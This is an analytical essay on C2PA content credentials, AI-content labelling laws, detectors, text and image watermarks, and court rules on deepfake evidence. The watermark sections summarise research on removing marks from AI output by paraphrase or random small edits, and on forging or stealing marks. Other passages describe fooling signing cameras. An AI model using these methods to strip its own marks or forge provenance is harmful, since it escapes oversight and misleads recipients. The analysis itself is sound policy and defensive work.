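C2PA says in its FAQs that faking a Content Credential would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which is infeasible with today's technology. That is true of forging a signature without the key. But there are ways to get a false picture accepted without breaking the cryptography, and the easiest of them determines how hard the whole system is to fool.

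The simplest way to get a fake signed is to display an AI-generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a certified camera. The camera hashes what its sensor recorded and signs it. The record is accurate, since this camera did take this picture at this time, but a viewer will think the camera was pointed at a real event. A camera that also measured and signed the distance to each part of the scene could reveal that it was photographing a flat surface. Without such a check, the faker needs only a camera, a screen and some care with reflections. Better image generators make the result more convincing without making it harder to sign.

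A faker can also misuse a signing key. Many devices keep the private key in a protected chip so that no one can copy it. Young and colleagues point out that devices are much less protected against a hostile program on the same device that asks the chip to sign something. The problem is worst on ordinary computers, where the owner can change any program. Phones are better protected because they can report whether the camera software is running unmodified. Even so, in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image that passed as an unedited photograph from the Pixel camera app, which holds the higher security level. Buchanan argued that language models are helping people find flaws in phones faster than Google can send out fixes.

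Taking control of a key can be expensive, but the faker can spread the cost over many pictures. If it costs 5,000 to take over one device and the faker signs 10,000 false pictures before anyone notices, each picture costs 0.50. The only way to raise that cost is to detect the misuse quickly and get every recipient's software to reject the key, as Nikon tried to do in 2025.

### The Nikon Z6 III

In August 2025 Nikon released new software for its Z6 III camera that added C2PA signing, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. The camera was the first Nikon product to support the company's Authenticity Service, which issued the certificates. Within about a week, a photographer known as Horshack got a certified Z6 III to sign a picture from a camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*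 (2025) reported that the resulting photograph passed authentication checks. Horshack later got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image. A fault in the camera's software made it apply valid signatures to pictures it should have refused to sign, so he did not need to break a hash or a signature.

Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduces Nikon's first notice, in which the company confirmed "an issue" and announced that it was suspending the service while it worked on a solution. In a second notice, which Nikon Rumors also published, Nikon told users it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Revoking a certificate means declaring it invalid before its expiry date, usually because someone may have misused the key.

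Neither step stopped the fakes from passing. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's online service. Verification software could have checked whether a certificate was still valid, but heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* confirms that it did not do so by default. Nikon could not change this default because other companies run the verification tools.

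Golaszewski and colleagues date the actual revocation to November 2025. More than six months later, they found that Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature on one of Horshack's AI images as valid, while another certified tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

C2PA made the lookup optional because an authority that receives an online query about a certificate can learn something about who is checking which files. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that the software could instead download a complete list of revoked certificates, which would reveal much less, but that C2PA's rules forbid this. The Content Authenticity Initiative also argues that timestamps make online lookups unnecessary because they show that a file was signed while its certificate was valid.

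The timestamp argument works if the certificate expired or someone stole the key after the picture was signed, but not if the fault existed from the start. A false picture signed in September 2025, two months before the revocation, could carry a correct timestamp from when the certificate was still valid. Rejecting it would mean rejecting every picture signed with that certificate since the fault appeared, including the genuine ones. Golaszewski and colleagues also showed that someone can replace the timestamp in a record without the checking software detecting the change.

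C2PA adopted some of their recommendations in version 2.3 of its specification, in January 2026, but addressed none of the others in version 2.4 that April. They advise against relying on the system for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until C2PA fixes the problems. Most of these faults look repairable, for example by requiring every checking tool to look up revoked certificates, but no rule change would stop someone from photographing a screen.

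Revocation also punishes the wrong people. Every honest owner of a revoked certificate loses the ability to sign, while a faker loses little except some of what they could gain from a compromised camera. Because C2PA's core format certifies products but not people, a recipient who discovers a fake may know which camera signed it without knowing whom to hold responsible. The faker's penalty, L in the earlier model, may therefore be close to zero.

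### People who cannot sign, or dare not

Some honest producers can supply a signature more easily than others. Canon (2026) designed its signing system for news organisations. The system supports two camera models, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, and began in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The Nikon Z6 III cost about $2,700 in the United States in September 2025. A person who films a police beating on an old phone has no comparable way to prove where the video came from. Young and colleagues note that people may need other evidence for recordings of human rights abuses, and warn that the public could come to discredit real media that lacks a provenance record.

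Other producers have the equipment but need to stay anonymous. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* found that users can remove some kinds of sensitive data from a record, such as the location, but not others. In its own assessment of possible harms, which the paper cites, C2PA acknowledges that removed information may still be accessible in some cases and that governments could misuse the system.

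In *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026, the human rights group WITNESS, itself a member of C2PA, described seven ways the records could expose people. Masnick (2026) recounts one about a documentary filmmaker. She uses editing software that supports C2PA because her international distributors require it, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She later wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Although she never used AI or set out to prove anything about her footage, the record attached to the file might reveal who she is.

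C2PA says that using the format is optional and that a record need not identify anyone. Its core specification does not support attributing content to individuals or organisations, although some groups are developing extensions that do. C2PA describes the specification fairly, but companies decide what their products record. Nikon's manual lists the photographer among the details its cameras can include, and the World Privacy Forum warns that products could override C2PA's privacy guidance.

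Whether use stays optional also depends on other people. The filmmaker could refuse the software, but she would lose her distributors. In a presentation on possible harms, WITNESS raised the possibility of a government requiring journalists to identify themselves through the system. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, expects platforms may soon flag or prioritise files with a verified origin. Photographers who stay out would then lose part of their audience, even if no law required them to sign.

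Leaving out the photographer's name may not be enough to hide their identity. If a camera signs every picture with the same key, anyone can tell that the pictures came from one camera, and a single picture published under the photographer's name will link them to the rest. Paquin discusses ways for signers to use a pseudonym or remain anonymous. Group signatures, a long-established cryptographic method, also let a reader confirm that one of a news agency's photographers signed a picture without learning which one. In some versions the agency can identify the signer, so it could dismiss a photographer who signs fakes, but photographers would have to trust it not to reveal their names, even to a government that demands them.

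## Unmarked files: labelling laws, detectors and what a recipient can infer

Most pictures reach recipients without a Content Credential. Lawmakers could respond by making AI companies mark synthetic files, or by making people prove that their own recordings are authentic. A faker can avoid a duty to mark by using software that adds no mark or by removing the mark. A duty to prove authenticity is harder to avoid, because recipients would disbelieve a file without proof, but it would burden every honest photographer, including those who cannot sign their files. Lawmakers in the EU, California and China have so far mostly chosen marking.

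### Who has to mark what

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets different duties for providers and deployers. Providers, who put AI systems on the market, must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text so that software can recognise them, and must make a means of detection available. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI text on matters of public interest unless someone has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. The duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a provider that fails to mark now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

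The labelling duty does not cover many of the people likely to make fakes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a private person who makes a deepfake and spreads it on social media has no duty to label it. Platforms that only pass content on have no duty under Article 50 either, although the guidelines strongly encourage them to preserve marks. The Act therefore relies on the provider's hidden mark, which the faker may be able to remove. The guidelines say that marks should withstand deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible, so providers need not use methods that do not yet exist.

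Providers of open-source AI systems have the same marking duty, but people who run these systems on their own computers can change the code. Removing one line switched off the watermark in Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022.

The European Commission's guidelines require providers to design AI agents that tell people they are dealing with an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A software maintainer who received a bug report from such an agent would know whom to question. A mark on the report might not include this information, since providers don't have to record the content's full history. Source code is exempt from marking, so an AI-written patch can arrive unmarked even if the AI's provider obeys the law.

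The Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 sets out one way for companies to comply. It is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show regulators that their own measures are adequate. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* explains that the Code requires at least two marking techniques where necessary, because no single one is good enough. For a picture, a provider would normally combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark. IPTC thinks C2PA is the only technology that meets the metadata requirement. For free-form text, which cannot carry metadata, one mark is enough, according to PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

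By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image company Midjourney was not on the European Commission's list. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates, but PLMJ notes that they will use internal benchmarks and industry practice until recognised benchmarks exist. A provider can therefore still choose a test that its own marks pass.

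California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), it required providers to put a hidden disclosure in synthetic images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and give the public a free detection tool. The visible disclosure was optional, so a user who wanted to deceive could leave it off. TechInformed points out that these duties did not cover text.

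The Act originally applied only to AI systems with more than one million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that a new law, SB 1000, removed this threshold on 30 September with immediate effect and rewrote the rules on detection and provenance. A 2025 amendment had already extended the Act to large platforms, websites that host AI models for download, and makers of devices that record pictures or sound. As passed, the amendment requires device makers to let users attach a record of origin to their recordings, starting with devices first produced for sale in 2028. This should help honest people prove that a recording is authentic.

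China gives platforms more responsibility. Measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to put hidden labels in file metadata and visible labels on many kinds of synthetic content. People who post synthetic content must declare it. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers when a file is AI-generated. When the label is missing, platforms must mark the file as possibly AI-generated if the poster declares it, or as suspected AI-generated if they find other traces of AI. A user who accepts responsibility for labelling can still ask a provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider must then keep a log for at least six months, so the authorities may be able to trace who received the copy.

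| Duty | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | AI providers | AI providers, for images, video and audio | AI providers |
| Visible label | Professional users, for deepfakes and some text | Optional for the user, as the law stood in August 2026 | AI providers, unless the user takes over the duty; people who post must declare AI content |
| Platforms | No duty under Article 50 | Duties from January 2027 | Must check files and label them |
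| Proof that a recording is authentic | No duty | Device makers must offer it, from 2028 | No duty |

None of these laws requires photographers to prove that their pictures are real. But recipients could impose that burden by distrusting every file that lacks a credential.

### What a missing credential means

Suppose that 90% of the pictures a recipient sees are genuine. A share *a* of the genuine pictures carries a Content Credential, and fakes never do. An unsigned picture is then genuine with probability

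0.9(1 − a) / (0.9(1 − a) + 0.1).

The numerator is the share of all pictures that are genuine but unsigned. The denominator is that share plus the share that are fake, since all the fakes are unsigned. The table shows the result and what happens if the recipient rejects every unsigned picture in a set of 1,000.

| Share of genuine pictures signed | Probability that an unsigned picture is genuine | Genuine pictures rejected | Fakes rejected |
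|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 810 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 9 | 100 |

At the 0.22% that IPTC found in mid-2026, the probability that an unsigned picture is genuine stays at 0.90, so rejecting unsigned pictures would discard nearly nine genuine ones for each fake.

The default rule should therefore depend on adoption and on how much harm each mistake does. If accepting a fake is as bad as rejecting a genuine picture, the recipient should accept unsigned pictures until eight in nine genuine ones are signed, and reject them after that. If rejecting a genuine picture is ten times worse, as it might be with evidence of a massacre, the recipient should accept unsigned pictures until adoption is just under 99%. If accepting a fake is ten times worse, as with a photo that supports a large insurance claim, an unsigned picture isn't enough even when nobody signs.

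Recipients should base their estimates on the share of genuine pictures that arrive signed, which may be far lower than the share that cameras sign. If cameras sign 90% of genuine pictures but platforms strip the credentials from half of those, only 45% arrive signed. This raises the probability that an unsigned picture is genuine from 0.47 to 0.83. These figures assume that fakes are never signed, which is too generous because anyone with a certified camera can photograph a screen. If a fifth of fakes and 90% of genuine pictures carried credentials, the probability of being genuine would be 0.53 for an unsigned picture and 0.98 for a signed one.

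Judging unsigned pictures by the average adoption rate can be very unfair to people who cannot sign. Suppose 99% of genuine pictures overall are signed, but witnesses in a war zone have only old phones that don't support the format. If fakes are no more common among their pictures than elsewhere, an unsigned picture from them is genuine with probability 0.9, but a recipient who uses the overall rate will put it at 0.08. The recipient could use that group's adoption rate instead, but fakers would then have a reason to pose as witnesses with old phones. The recipient would therefore need other evidence of origin, such as a conversation with the witness or landmarks that match the claimed location. As signing spreads, honest people without it will have to provide more of this evidence to be believed.

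Viewers would be mistaken to relax because a file carries no AI mark. Suppose that 90 of 100 files are real, eight are synthetic but harmless, and two are synthetic and meant to deceive. If the harmless synthetic files keep their marks and the deceivers remove theirs, 92 files are unmarked. An unmarked file is then 98% likely to be real, up from 90%, but the chance that it is meant to deceive has also risen slightly, from 2% to 2.2%.

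### How well people and detectors do

A recipient can also look for signs of AI in the file itself, but most people do this badly with pictures. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best with portraits and worst with landscapes. The researchers work at Microsoft, and they reported that a detector the company was developing was right more than 95% of the time on both real and synthetic pictures.

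How far a recipient can trust a flag depends on how common synthetic pictures are. If 100 of 1,000 pictures are synthetic, and the players' 62% accuracy and the detector's 95% apply equally to real and synthetic pictures, a person would flag 62 synthetic pictures and 342 real ones, so only 15% of the flagged pictures would be synthetic. The detector would flag 95 synthetic pictures and 45 real ones, so 68% would be synthetic. If only 10 of the 1,000 pictures were synthetic, the detector's figure would fall to 16%, because it would still flag about 50 real ones. With 100 synthetic pictures, a person who believed every picture was real would be right 90% of the time but never catch a fake, while a person who relied on their own eye would be right 62% of the time.

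Some readers are much better than others at recognising AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, had such people judge 300 non-fiction articles, and the majority vote of five experienced readers was wrong about only one. But few recipients can have five experienced readers check everything they receive.

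Commercial text detectors are cheaper, and the best have few false alarms. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages and AI-written counterparts. Only one, Pangram, could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less and still detect AI text reliably. At that rate, a university that checked 100,000 human-written essays would still wrongly flag up to 500 of them. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven older detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers.

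Detectors that do well on a test set may also fail on the files people share. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from real files, open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match forensic analysts. AI companies have since replaced many of the generators used in these studies, so unaided viewers probably do worse today.

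### Reading, removing and forging watermarks

A watermark reader looks for a pattern that the provider deliberately added. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the version in its Claude language models, which builds on a method from Google DeepMind. When several words would fit equally well, a model normally uses a random number to choose one. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. The text still looks ordinary, but anyone with the key can test whether its words match the choices the key would have produced.

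A simplified example shows why a watermark is easier to detect in longer text. Suppose that wherever the model has a free choice of word, the key marks half of the suitable words as favoured, with a different half each time. Suppose also that marked text uses a favoured word at 70% of these places on average, while unmarked text does so at 50% by chance. After 200 free choices, marked text should have about 140 favoured words, and unmarked text would have that many less than once in 100 million times. After 20 choices, marked text should have about 14, and unmarked text would have that many about 6% of the time. Editing also weakens the evidence. If an editor replaces 120 of the 200 words, the expected number falls to 116, and about one unmarked text in 70 would have that many.

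Some texts leave little choice of words, however long they are. The word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica", so the watermarking key cannot affect it. Anthropic says code usually carries less of a watermark for the same reason. It also warns, in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, that six of its older models may not mark text reliably if users change the settings that control how words are chosen.

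A detected watermark shows that an AI system probably chose some of the words, but not that the ideas or facts came from it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that text written by a person can carry the watermark even if Claude only proofread it. Anthropic thinks light proofreading will usually change too few words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. If a refugee writes a statement and has Claude translate it, a reader who treats the watermark as proof of fabrication could dismiss true testimony.

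Each reader recognises only its own provider's marks. IPTC notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload a file to each company's system. If they used 20 readers, each with a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, an unmarked file would trigger at least one false alarm 18% of the time. The Code requires signatories to have a solution to this problem by 2 February 2027, such as a public signpost in the file that shows which reader to use.

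Having another AI model rewrite a text can be enough to remove its watermark. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) found that a research watermark survived strong paraphrasing by people, but detecting it then took about 800 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Image watermarks can be fragile too. In a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little damage to the pictures (Shamshad et al., 2025).

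Theory also gives reason to doubt that any watermark can resist a determined attacker. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues, describes how an attacker could remove a watermark without its key, using one program that makes small random changes to the output and another that judges whether the result is still as good. The attacker runs them repeatedly, keeping only the changes that preserve quality. After enough changes, the output is close to a random pick from all equally good outputs. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of those, so it will almost certainly miss this one.

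The argument assumes that a series of small changes can reach most outputs of equal quality. A faker who must preserve a specific face has less room to make changes than one who needs any convincing picture of a riot. But more capable AI should help the faker, because it can make better changes and judge the results more accurately.

An attacker who forges a watermark can make a real file look synthetic. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, queried watermarked models to learn their patterns. For less than $50, they could imitate or remove the text watermarks they studied with an average success rate above 80%. Müller and colleagues (2025) copied two types of image watermark onto unrelated pictures using a single watermarked image. These were research watermarks, so commercial ones may be harder to forge.

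Putting two marks on each file, as the Code requires for pictures, makes it harder to hide that the file is synthetic, because a faker has to remove both. But if recipients treat either mark as proof that a picture is synthetic, an attacker can discredit a real photograph by forging only the easier one.

### Whether viewers should have to check

The measured results support the ITU workshop's advice to keep the burden for deepfakes off consumers, at least where the burden means spotting fakes by eye, which people do little better than by guessing. Asking viewers to check would also waste effort, since a million people spending one minute each on the same video would take nearly 17,000 hours, and most would lack the tools or training to reach a reliable answer. *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024) rated visible labels poorly because they also rely on the viewer's perception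 and motivation, and because bad actors can easily avoid them.

The EU AI Act requires information about AI content to reach people by the time they are first exposed to it. For hidden marks, the European Commission's guidelines interpret first exposure as the moment when someone who wants to verify a file opens a detection tool. Viewers therefore have to become suspicious of a file before they get the information, which leaves them with more to do than the Act's marking duty suggests.

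Someone suspicious of a text may be unable to check it. Anthropic offers the public a free checker for Content Credentials in files, but opens its watermark reader only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers. The Code also restricts less reliable watermark readers to specialists. Limited access makes it harder for fakers to edit a text and retest it until the mark disappears, but it is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which say that providers must make detection available to the people who may see the content.

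Viewers still need some scepticism, because marks mostly fail to catch people who set out to deceive, and they cannot show that a caption is true. Sometimes the recipient is also the person who can check most easily. A parent who gets a call in a child's voice asking for money can hang up and ring the child's usual number. This takes a minute and works however good the imitation is.

Distrusting everything would be a mistake, since in the earlier example viewers would reject nine genuine pictures for every fake. It would also help people who want to dismiss real recordings of their own misconduct, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. It seems reasonable to expect viewers to verify a file before they send money or accuse someone because of it, but not to judge the origin of every picture they scroll past.

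Platforms are better placed to do routine checks because they can examine a file once for all its viewers. China already requires them to do this. Elsewhere, some platforms label AI posts voluntarily, but Indicator's tests showed that they miss many.

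## Courts: a burden that shifts between the parties

A viewer can scroll past a doubtful recording, but a court may have to decide a case on it. Usually one side wants the court to accept the recording and the other wants it thrown out. Unlike a platform or a viewer, the court can therefore make one side bring evidence and, if the evidence is good enough, make the other side answer it.

### What a recording needs to reach a jury

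In United States federal courts, the burden falls first on the party that offers the recording, called the proponent. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the proponent must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the recording is what the proponent claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording authentic, and the jury later decides whether it is.

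Suppose Ana sues her former employer over an unpaid $40,000 bonus. She offers a recording of a phone call in which her manager promises to pay it. She testifies that she was on the call and that the recording matches what she heard. The company replies that the call never took place and that Ana cloned the manager's voice with AI. Ana's testimony is normally enough to admit the recording under Rule 901(a), so the jury will hear it and weigh the two accounts.

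This test is very easy for honest proponents to pass and only a little harder for dishonest ones. If Ana is willing to lie under oath, she needs only a voice-cloning program and some samples of the manager's voice. A colleague who knows the manager well might also honestly mistake a cloned voice for the real one and vouch for it.

### How draft Rule 901(c) moves the burden

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted Rule 901(c), a procedure for such disputes. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) contains the draft text and an explanatory note.

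Under the draft, the company would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated all or part of the recording, even if the judge was not convinced. Its lawyer could not just call the recording a deepfake. The company might present records obtained directly from the phone network that show no call at that time, or an expert who found the same two seconds of background noise repeating throughout. It would normally have to tell Ana before the trial that it planned to present such evidence.

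Ana would then have to show the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic. Her own testimony would no longer be enough in most cases, because a witness may sincerely believe that a deepfake is real. She could hand over the phone with the original file, show that a backup service stored the file that evening, or produce an email in which the manager mentions the bonus. The jury would hear the recording only if she persuades the judge, and it could still decide that the recording is fake. One sentence in the committee's report assigns this duty to the opponent, but the draft rule and its note assign it to the proponent.

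The change matters most when both sides have some evidence. Say the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the recording is authentic, but accepts that a reasonable jury might put it at 60%. Under Rule 901(a), the judge lets the jury hear it. Under the draft, the judge would exclude it if the company had produced its phone records, but would let the jury hear it if the company had produced nothing.

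NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025) describes a rival proposal by Maura Grossman, a specialist in law and computing, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, under which judges would weigh a challenged item's value as evidence against the prejudice it could cause. A judge could then demand stronger proof that a recording is genuine if it would do great damage were it false. The committee's draft applies the same standard to a recording about a parking space as to one that could convict someone of murder. That makes it more predictable, but it doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

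The committee's draft also covers only fakes made with generative AI. If Ana had cut real phrases from old voicemails and joined them in an ordinary audio editor, the company could not use the new procedure, and her testimony would still get the recording to the jury. The committee wants advice on whether to extend the draft to all AI, but the extension would not cover the audio editor either.

The right rule is less clear when the manager has only a sworn denial, which a reasonable jury could believe. If a denial is enough to trigger an inquiry, anyone willing to lie under oath can force the other side to meet the higher standard. If it isn't, a manager whose voice Ana did clone may be unable to start an inquiry. Detectors often fail on files from outside the laboratory, and better fakes will leave experts fewer traces to find. Challengers will increasingly have to rely on evidence from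 outside the file, such as the phone network's records, which Ana can't change by improving the voice.

### Why an accusation is not enough

The committee wants challengers to bring evidence partly because a false accusation is so easy to make. Suppose parties offer courts 1,000 recordings, of which 10 are fakes, and proving a genuine one authentic costs $5,000. If an accusation alone triggered an inquiry, and opponents accused half the recordings, including all the fakes, honest proponents would have to spend $2.45 million on the other 490. Some could not afford it and would lose genuine evidence. Now suppose opponents must bring evidence first, and can do so against eight of the fakes and, mistakenly, against 12 genuine recordings. Honest proponents would spend $60,000, but two fakes would reach the jury under the ordinary test. If fakes improved and opponents could bring evidence against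 only three, seven would reach the jury.

A person caught on a genuine recording may still claim it is fake, hoping for the liar's dividend. In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid gives the example of lawyers who claim someone tampered with genuine police body camera footage. He thinks this could work where people distrust the police. The liar's dividend grows as people become more familiar with deepfakes, even if nobody ever brings one to court.

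The main experiments on the liar's dividend are about politicians. For *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals and then hypothetical responses from the politicians involved. A false claim that the story was misinformation increased support for the politician, and helped more than an apology or silence did. The claim worked when participants had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had seen it on video.

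The video result is somewhat reassuring for courts, but it predates today's video generators, and people may now more readily believe that a video is fake. Unlike survey participants, jurors hear from both sides and have longer to examine the evidence, which should make an empty denial less effective. But a criminal defence lawyer needs only to create reasonable doubt, while a politician has to keep people's support.

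Warning jurors about deepfakes could make the problem worse. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested warnings about deepfakes in two online experiments published in 2022. The warnings did not help participants recognise manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to think real ones were fake. Thomson Reuters quotes Grossman warning that too much emphasis on deepfakes will make jurors cynical about all evidence, while jurors who get no guidance may start inspecting recordings using their own methods.

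Judges already have some ways to stop lawyers from spreading baseless doubt. The committee's note cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, which nobody had connected to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Professional rules also forbid lawyers from raising a frivolous deepfake defence, as Mitchell points out on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website. But a lawyer whose client swears that a recording is fake may have enough of a basis to argue it, and the rules do not bind people who represent themselves.

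### Should courts wait for more deepfakes?

The committee has not approved its draft, and in May 2026 it concluded that a change to Rule 901 was not yet warranted. It found few examples of courts dealing with possible deepfakes. In a survey of federal judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, only 15 said they had dealt with the issue. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) puts the total surveyed at 931, so the share was 1.6%.

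Some experts think courts can manage without a new rule even if deepfakes become common. Starling Lab (2026) summarises a talk by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, who argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools they needed and still thinks so. Judges adapted when photographs and film were new, often by asking for negatives or looking closely at timestamps. A rule written too early could also become outdated or encourage lawyers to challenge recordings they would otherwise have accepted.

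The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges can report only the disputes that someone raised. If Ana's recording is fake but the company settles because it cannot prove that, no judge will report the fake. The survey also left out state courts, which hear most American cases, including nearly all divorces and evictions.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, the best-known case of a courtroom deepfake, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted video testimony to a state court in Alameda County, California. *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* (Heaton, Cleary and Navin) describes how Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness hardly moved her face and seemed to repeat her mannerisms. The judge identified the video as an AI-generated imitation of a real person. She threw out the case and penalised the plaintiffs for intentionally submitting false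 evidence, according to University of Colorado Boulder (2025).

Losing the whole case is a heavy penalty for faking evidence, since even a party with a good case gets nothing. But the judge caught this video by eye, from flaws that a better generator would not have left. The case shows that a court can punish a crude fake under its existing powers, but it is little evidence of how courts will handle a good one.

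Waiting also has a drawback because courts change their rules slowly. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, proposed that judges rather than juries should decide whether challenged evidence is authentic. She predicted in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that the committee's earlier decision to wait would leave judges without new tools for at least three to five years. Delfino (2025) argues that existing authentication standards may not be enough to detect AI fakes and that courts lack clear guidance.

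The committee plans to finish the wording now and keep it in reserve. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* describes this as a provision ready for rapid use if problems arise. Adoption may not be quick, however, because the committee has never released the draft for public comment, which normally comes first. A modest change to Rule 609, on the use of past convictions against witnesses, received permission for public comment in June 2025. The committee recommended final approval 11 months later, and further approvals are still needed. Releasing Rule 901(c) for comment now would save much of that time without committing anyone to adopt it.

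The committee planned a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the draft is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. That month, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could challenge US courts, and OpenAI said courts may have no reliable way to spot them, IBTimes UK reported. If OpenAI is right, the low number in the survey is less reassuring, because judges may have missed fakes. The draft would also help less than its supporters hope, because a challenger who cannot spot a fake will struggle to produce the evidence needed to start an inquiry.

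The draft now seems further from adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. For now, Ana only needs to satisfy Rule 901(a).

### Ontario's penalty for not disclosing AI

Canadian lawyers also expect more deepfakes and more false claims that real evidence is fake (Mach, 2026, *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*). Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed a stricter response. If a court finds that material is AI-generated and that nobody disclosed this, it would presume the material inadmissible (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). The committee has sent its proposal to the province's attorney general, and its chair,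 Justice Peter Lauwers, expected revised wording in November 2026.

The presumption gives parties a strong reason to disclose their use of AI. Suppose Ana's call was real, but she used an AI program to remove traffic noise from the recording. If she discloses this, the court can ask which program she used and whether it changed any words. If she doesn't, and the court treats the recording as AI-generated, it may exclude the recording even though every word is accurate. Under the US draft, she could keep the recording in evidence by showing that it was more likely than not authentic.

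Ontario's presumption is much less useful when the parties dispute whether AI was involved. If Ana swears that she used none and the company swears that she did, the court has to resolve that question before the presumption applies. Someone who set out to make a deepfake would never disclose it, and would lose it as evidence only if the court found out. The rule should therefore work well against careless or slightly dishonest use of AI, but it adds little to a court's existing power to reject false evidence from a skilled faker.

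### Evidence that everyone knows came from AI

Sometimes the parties agree that AI produced the evidence but disagree about whether it is correct. For example, a program might compare two paintings and report that one is a copy of the other. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) treats such disputes separately from suspected deepfakes, as does the committee in draft Rule 707.

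If a human expert compared the paintings, Rule 702 would require the proponent to show that the expert's methods were reliable. A party might avoid this by having an assistant run the program and read out the answer. Draft Rule 707 would close that gap by requiring the proponent to show that the output helps the jury or judge, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The opponent would not have to raise any doubt first.

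After public comments, the committee rewrote the draft so that the proponent would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system. In exceptional cases, other proof would be enough, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate. The note advises judges to consider whether independent evaluators have tested the system and whether the opponent has access to it. A company that sells such a system could refuse access, but this guidance gives it a reason to allow outside testing if it wants courts to accept the results.

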